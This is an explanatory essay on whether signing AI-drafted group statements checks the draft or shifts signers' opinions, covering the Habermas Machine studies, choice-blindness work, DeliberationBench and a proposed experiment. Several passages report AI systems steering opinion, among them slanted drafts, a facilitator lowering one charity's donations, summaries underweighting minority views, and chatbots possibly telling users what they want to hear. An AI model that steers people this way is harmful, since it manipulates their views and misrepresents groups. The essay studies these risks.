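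Wu's choice blindness experiment with AI answers has the same limit, since it tested whether people accept a switched choice, not whether their attitudes later change. Of the 50 participants, 39 let all four of their switches pass, but nine people who had never objected to a switch described it afterwards. Counting later questionnaire answers, Wu found some sign of awareness in 40 percent of participants. Some justifications fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. These results resemble the silent noticing that Grassi and colleagues found with photographs, and they are another reason not to treat accepting an answer as believing it.

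Reading AI text can change people's attitudes even if they never endorse it. In a further study by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading paragraphs from their first study. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and it disappeared for those in which AI had changed this least. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated topics, with or without an AI summary at the top. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance. Neither study asked participants to endorse the text.

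### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-studied system for drafting group statements is the Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. As *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* explains, groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

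1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate group statements from these paragraphs.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member had written. A simulated election combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system repeated the process to produce several winning statements.
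4. The members rated how strongly they agreed with each of these statements and ranked them. A real election, under the same rules, picked one.
5. Each member privately criticised that statement. The system used the critiques, along with the original opinions, to produce a revised set.
6. The members rated and ranked the revised statements, then chose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

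The elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose two of five members rank three statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins. The method therefore tends to favour a statement that most people find tolerable over one that two people love and the rest dislike. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method uses the sizes of the majorities to decide the winner.

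The drafting model was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on their rankings. The whole system is therefore designed to produce statements that people approve of, and it does this well. In a test against people who had been trained and promised a bonus, group members preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time.

Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. Dissonance theory suggests this may be because people value a text more after working to improve it. To test this, another 245 people all wrote critiques and then ranked statements, some of which took the critiques into account. They preferred the statements that did. So members were responding at least partly to the content of the text, not just to the effort they had put in.

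### What happened to participants' opinions

Before and after each session of three questions, participants rated how far they agreed with a position statement on each question, such as "taxes are too high". The researchers then measured group agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. A three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split 60, and a unanimous group 100.

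Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of participants. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 percent to 38.6 percent. When one member of a divided group of five switches from the minority to the majority, the agreement score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points equals a net gain of one such switch per five group discussions, or one participant in 25. More people than that must have changed their ratings, but many of them stayed on the same side or were offset by others who switched the opposite way.

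When members disagreed at the start of a discussion, the majority grew more often (29 to 32 percent of cases) than the minority did (20 to 26 percent). The average rating also moved towards the majority's side. The researchers estimated this shift at 0.52 log-odds in the first set of participants. Dividing by 1.81, a standard conversion, gives a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3, about the same as the effect of writing an essay in the multilab dissonance experiment.

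In 30 percent of discussions, participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 percent they said that it had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. In at least a quarter of cases, therefore, people said that their view was unchanged but that the group's text now expressed it better than their own. The group's text may indeed have expressed the same view better, as many of Röttger's writers felt about their AI paragraphs, or their view may have shifted without their noticing.

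The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in a virtual citizens' assembly that met for an hour a week over three weeks. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether overall opinion changed. Agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence of change was weaker for the minimum wage, net zero and national pride, and opinions on Brexit did not change.

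Participants gave all these ratings immediately before and after the discussions, about an hour apart. The main paper reports no later ones, so it is unknown whether the shifts lasted beyond that afternoon. Later ratings would have been easy to collect in the assembly, where the same people returned the following week, but they discussed new questions.

### Which part of the process changed people's minds?

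Participants could have changed their minds because they met new arguments, learned what others in the group thought, read a persuasive draft, or endorsed it. To test whether learning other people's views was enough to change minds, the researchers recruited another 372 people, who rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their agreement fell by only half a point. The table compares what the two kinds of group did.

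| | Habermas Machine groups | Groups without mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Learned what other members thought | Through the group statements | By reading their opinions |
| Read group statements | Yes | No |
| Rated their agreement with the statements | Yes | No |
| Wrote a critique | Yes | No |
| Change in group agreement | Up 6 to 9 points | None |

People in the unmediated groups read the other members' arguments in full and could see where each of them stood, but they did not converge. This counts against either of these causing convergence on its own. The evidence is weakened, though, because the researchers recruited these people separately instead of assigning them at random.

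The design cannot separate the effects of the last three activities in the table, because everyone who read a group statement also had to say how much they agreed with it. Critiques may matter less, since nobody wrote them in the contest against human mediators and opinions still converged when the group preferred the human's statement. This also suggests that convergence has little to do with whether an AI wrote the statement. But the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of selected discussions, and even there people both read and rated the statement.

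The researchers also found that the more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the rest of the group's initial views. They take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But because the experiment did not vary endorsement independently, the result could equally mean that people whom the others had already persuaded were happier with the statement, or that easygoing people both endorse statements more strongly and change their views more.

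One detail of the results is awkward for the idea that people simply drift towards whatever draft they approve. The researchers estimated where each statement stood between the two sides by analysing its text. Minority members made up 29 percent of divided groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions exactly that weight, but the revised statements gave them 36 percent. Suppose the majority rates a position 6 out of 7 and the minority rates it 2. The group's average is then:

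0.71 × 6 + 0.29 × 2 = 4.84

A revised statement would stand at about:

0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 2 = 4.56

The average moved towards the majority. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards that statement, the average would have fallen slightly, towards the minority. Minority members may have moved further than majority members, perhaps because the statement showed them they were outnumbered. The measure of a text's position is also imprecise, so the result is puzzling for the simplest version of the idea but doesn't refute it.

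### Would people follow a slanted draft?

The Habermas Machine's statements sometimes leaned more to one side than the group did, so the researchers could check whether opinions moved the same way. They found no clear link. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side of the median opinion did not move further towards the majority, and in the citizens' assembly, a lean towards agreeing with the position did not reliably predict a shift towards agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites this analysis as a way to monitor such systems for unfair influence.

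This result is reassuring, but it does not test slanted drafts. Nobody deliberately slanted the statements, and the accidental slants may have been too slight to have much effect. The slants also depended on what the members had written, so groups that saw a slanted statement may have differed in other ways. The assembly estimate was in the worrying direction (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), and a modest effect would fit the data about as well as no effect. The writing-assistant experiments did use deliberate slants, and attitudes shifted toward them, but the participants were writing their own text and had no group to represent.

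Other systems may weight opinions less evenly than the Habermas Machine, whose revised statements gave minority positions slightly too much weight. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models' summaries of 3,000 opinions on ten questions, collected from people in the United States. The summaries tended to give minority positions too little weight. People judged the summaries, but the study did not measure whether reading them changed anyone's view. The problem may get worse as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues note that it is already hard to check a statement that combines 1,000 opinions, some of which the model could have made up. They suggest building such a statement in stages, starting with tables of ten people, so that participants can inspect the text at each stage.

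Two other studies from 2026 deal with AI and group opinion but not with approving a draft. Revel measured attitudes before people reflected on an issue and again after they discussed it in a group. Attitudes moved by an average of 0.73 points among people who had reflected with an AI chatbot, 0.76 among those who had used a fixed exercise and 0.79 among those who had done neither. The chatbot therefore seems not to have changed how far people moved overall. The figures also show that people shift during an ordinary discussion, with no AI-drafted statement to approve. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines how a small bias could grow if an AI system keeps rewording the messages that people exchange, with each person's opinion influencing the next. It is about repeated exposure and includes no experiment on endorsement.

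None of these experiments isolates the signing effect. The Habermas Machine studies come closest to real ratification, and just one more randomly assigned condition, in which people read the final statement without rating or ranking anything, would have isolated the effect. Their participants also endorsed statements privately and online, with nothing at stake, whereas a delegate may have to sign a public declaration.

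## Does a signature check the draft or persuade the signer?

When members of a group sign an AI-drafted statement, signing may serve as a check on the draft, persuade them of it, or do both at different times. No experiment has yet separated these possibilities, but the order of events rules some of them out.

### The case for a check

People voting to ratify a text know that it isn't theirs and that they may refuse it. Many procedures also let them ask for changes, and members of the Habermas Machine groups usually preferred the version revised after their critiques. Even when people were shown false political answers as their own on a tablet, they corrected about half of them. People who know that a machine wrote the text don't have to doubt their own memory before objecting, so they should find a distortion easier to reject.

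The effects of signing can't influence someone's first decision about whether to sign, because they come after it. Even if signing later shifts her attitudes by ten points, that first decision is no less trustworthy.

The vote can still be a poor check for other reasons. A participant can compare the draft with her own opinion, but not with everyone else's. If she reads "most of us support the new tax", she may sign because she supports it herself, without knowing whether most of the others do. People may also sign to avoid standing out. In 1955 the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard proposed that people conform less to others' expectations when nobody can identify their judgement, which is an argument for a secret vote.

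People can also be pleased with a process that has steered them. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss how to divide a real donation budget among charities. In the larger of two studies, 675 people each took part in three five-minute discussions, two of them with an AI facilitator. Most preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although it didn't make turn-taking more equal. Agreement within groups did not significantly improve, but under one type of facilitator, the average share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than without a facilitator.

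Transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. The researchers had not planned the analysis of individual charities in advance, so the exact figure may not replicate. The participants also didn't ratify a text. But the study shows that neither satisfaction nor the level of agreement can rule out steering. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) examines groups of people and AI agents, and measures the strength of a consensus separately from how much the agents contributed to its wording and ideas.

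### The case for persuasion

If signing the statement moved people towards it, a survey taken a month after the vote isn't independent confirmation that the statement was right, because the vote helped to produce the agreement measured in the survey. This could happen even if everyone signed freely and answered honestly.

The best general evidence for such an effect is the meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues, which found that choosing something makes people like it somewhat more. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the same effect in choices about real money and did not find it. Participants first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse. Because people can be expected to take the better deal, the researchers could randomly assign them to choose or reject the original lottery without deceiving them.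 Participants then chose between the original lottery and a third one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the original almost equally often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected it.

This large experiment is good evidence against a general rule that people come to prefer whatever they have chosen, but weaker evidence about signatures. People learn nothing about their tastes from taking the lottery that obviously pays more, just as they learn nothing from eating brown bread on doctor's orders, so Bem's theory would predict little change. Someone who freely signs a debatable statement could learn more about herself.

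### What can affect what

The table sets out the order of events in a typical ratification, and what could already have changed a participant's view by each point.

| Event | What could already have changed the participant's view |
|---|---|
| Gives a private opinion | Neither the draft nor the signature |
| Signs or refuses the first draft | Reading the draft, expecting to sign or defend it |
| Explains or defends the statement | Reading and signing |
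| Votes on a revised draft | Reading, signing and any explaining |
| Answers a later survey | All of these, and outside events |

A persuasive draft can therefore win approval by changing people's minds before they sign. Expecting to defend it can also change their minds early, as it did for Greenwald's students, and thinking over the request to sign may do the same. Having signed can only affect their views afterward, so it can't influence the first signature.

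Signing one draft can make a person more willing to sign the next. Suppose Tom rates a tax at 45 out of 100 and will sign anything within 15 points of his own view. He would refuse a draft equivalent to a rating of 65. But if he first signs one at 57 and this moves his view to 50, the draft at 65 is now within his range. A series of revisions could therefore lead people to approve a text they would have rejected at the start. Organisers who ask for several votes can guard against this by also showing the final version to people who haven't voted on the earlier ones.

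Research on commitment suggests that signing could also make people less willing to withdraw their support when they hear a good objection. Signers who later defend the statement to friends or journalists have to find arguments for it, which may persuade them further.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 100 participants rate a proposed local tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour) before an AI drafts a statement for them. The draft reads "We support the new tax", which corresponds to a rating of 70. Reading it changes nobody's mind. Half the participants are lukewarm and think the draft goes too far, but they sign it anyway, and over the next week their ratings move ten points towards 70. Averaged over all 100 participants, the signing effect is five points.

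| Participants | Rating beforehand | Vote | Rating a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 opponents | 20 | Refuse | 20 |
| 50 lukewarm | 45 | Sign | 55 |
| 30 supporters | 70 | Sign | 70 |
| **Average rating** | **47.5** | | **52.5** |
| **Share above 50** | **30%** | **80% sign** | **80%** |

Only 30 percent favoured the tax when the AI wrote the draft. Eighty percent then approved the draft, and a week later a survey found that 80 percent favoured the tax. An organiser with only the last two figures would conclude that the vote had correctly captured what people thought. With the earlier ratings, the organiser would see the problem immediately, because their average was 22.5 points below the position that the draft attributed to the group.

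Support jumps from 30 to 80 percent because half the group started just below the midpoint. The average rating rises only to 52.5, still far from 70. If the organiser reported that average instead of counting supporters, the later survey would also show that the draft was inaccurate.

The earlier ratings show that the draft was unfaithful, but they don't show why opinions changed afterwards. Participants might have changed their minds after reading a newspaper article about the tax, for example. If the group holds a discussion before the AI writes the draft, the organiser should also collect ratings between the two. Otherwise a draft that accurately reflects people's new opinions could look like a distortion of their old ones.

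### Would the effect really be five points?

The five points come from the false-feedback experiments, where the average effect after a week was about 5 to 7 points. Strandberg and colleagues argue that this change depended on people forming a false belief about what they had said earlier. Signers don't form such a belief. They may have written down their own opinion an hour before, and they can think of their signature as a compromise.

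The distance between the person and the text probably matters as well. In the false-feedback experiments, the tablet moved answers by about 50 points on average, so the lasting shift was roughly 10 to 14 percent of that distance. Participants in the worked example start an average of 22.5 points from the draft. The same proportions would give:

0.10 × 22.5 ≈ 2.3 points

0.14 × 22.5 ≈ 3.2 points

Counting supporters can miss a shift in opinion or greatly exaggerate it. If the average effect were two points, the lukewarm participants would move from 45 to 49, and the share in favour would stay at 30 percent. If it were three points, they would reach 51, and the share would rise to 80 percent.

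A signature could also change attitudes more than these figures suggest. Strandberg and colleagues think further arguments for the false answers would probably have strengthened the change. People who sign a public statement may hear such arguments for months, or make them themselves.

### Should organisers ask for reasons?

Asking people to explain their votes may make the check stricter. In the false-feedback experiments, people who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the switched answers, although the difference could be due to chance. If people reacted the same way to a slanted draft, 55 out of 100 would approve it without giving reasons and 45 would approve it if they had to give them, so requiring reasons would change the result of a majority vote.

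But among people who accepted the false answers, those who explained them changed their attitudes more. If explaining caused any of that difference, asking signers for reasons could lead more of them to object while leaving those who still sign more convinced.

Organisers may be able to improve this trade-off by changing when they ask. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, found that when people with no earlier commitment have to justify themselves, they tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, and to think more carefully about both sides if they don't. Those who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

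Asking signers for reasons after the vote therefore encourages them to defend what they have signed. Asking before anyone sees the draft is more likely to make people consider objections, because they don't yet know what the group will say. Asking between reading and voting is riskier than it looks, because participants can infer from the draft what the others think, which may encourage them to conform.

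The rules also need to treat signing and refusing alike. If only people who refuse have to explain themselves, some lukewarm participants will sign to avoid the effort.

### When is a change of mind objectionable?

Attitude change after a signature isn't necessarily a fault, because deliberation is supposed to change minds. Strandberg and colleagues question whether people should ideally hold opinions so firmly that they would notice every switched answer. They find it encouraging that people can see merit in positions they had rejected.

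One test is whether people would still accept their change in attitude after learning how it came about. If someone signs a statement in favour of the tax and then finds out that the tax would save her bus route, she has a reason to support it that doesn't depend on her signature. But if she supports it mainly because she remembers signing, she might reconsider after learning that the draft had misrepresented the group.

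Organisers would also mislead people if they cited the later 80 percent in the worked example as proof that the draft was accurate, even if every participant was happy with their new opinion. This would be worse if the council that wanted the tax had also chosen the AI and written its instructions.

Outsiders usually can't see why each person changed their mind, so researchers look for indirect signs of steering. Revel treats opinion change after reflection with a chatbot as something that could be either constructive or the result of undesirable steering, and compares its direction with that in groups that didn't use the chatbot. On average, participants moved against facial recognition technology and against work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and the direction did not differ between the groups. This suggests that the chatbot wasn't systematically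 pushing people one way, but it doesn't show that the shared change was an improvement.

### Comparing AI influence with Deliberative Polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a more demanding standard in *DeliberationBench*. They compare the influence of AI models with opinion changes in Deliberative Polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and answers the survey again. People who disagree about whether a tax is a good idea may still agree that this is a fair way to form an opinion about it.

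The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who each rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. About three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six AI models, while the rest talked about travel. Everyone rated the proposals again.

Across the proposals, people who had discussed the topic tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in the earlier polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself explain the change. The six models had similar effects, even though participants found some of them more convincing and enjoyable than others.

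Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 and the party gap hardly changed. The rise was not clearly different from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

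They also acknowledge several limits to the standard. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, so no Deliberative Poll is completely free of bias. The polls reflect a Western liberal tradition, all the data come from the United States, and results go out of date. A model that gave people better information than a poll did could move them in the opposite direction for good reason and still score badly. For reasons like these, the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

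Deliberative Polls end with a second survey, not a jointly signed statement, so they are a useful comparison for ratification. Researchers could test whether people who sign an AI's draft change their views in the same direction as people who deliberate on the same question without a draft. But this comparison would not show whether the draft represented the group faithfully. If a Deliberative Poll had moved people towards the tax in the worked example, the effect of signing would count as a desirable influence by this test, even though the draft had claimed support that the group didn't have.

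### An experiment that would isolate the signing effect

To separate checking from persuasion, researchers need to vary both the text and what people do with it. Participants would first rate a policy privately, some weeks before the experiment. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four activities:

- seeing no text
- reading a draft
- reading a draft and being asked to sign it
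- reading a draft, being asked to sign it, and giving reasons for signing or refusing

In the last three, half the participants would receive a draft that matched the earlier ratings and half a slanted one, making seven groups in all. Some slanted drafts should overstate support for the policy and others should understate it, so that the researchers don't mistake a general drift in opinion for an effect of the slant. A separate organisation would ask for new ratings after a week and after two months.

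Approval rates would show how well the vote blocks slanted drafts. If 90 percent signed the faithful draft and 40 percent signed the slanted one, a two-thirds rule would block the slanted draft. If the figures were 90 and 80 percent, both drafts would pass.

The later ratings would show the signing effect. For the faithful draft, researchers would need to measure how far people moved towards the text, because signing might raise some people's ratings and lower others' without changing the average. Comparing the last two activities would show whether giving reasons leads to more refusals, more attitude change, or both.

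If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 250 people in each group, or roughly 1,750 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point signing effect. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 11,000. Adjusting for the earlier ratings could halve these numbers if they had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. A two-month wait would raise fewer ethical problems than it would in a choice blindness experiment, but the researchers would still have to tell participants at the end which drafts were slanted.

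Alós-Ferrer and Granic could control people's choices by making one lottery pay more, but researchers have no equivalent way to control who signs a disputed political statement. A partial solution, adapted from Chen and Risen, is to ask people who had only read the draft to sign it after their final rating. Their responses would show roughly who would have signed earlier, giving a fairer comparison for the actual signers.

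The match would be imperfect because some people would decide differently after two months, so the main estimate should still follow the intention-to-treat rule. Izuma and Murayama had a similar worry about the delayed choices in the holiday study.
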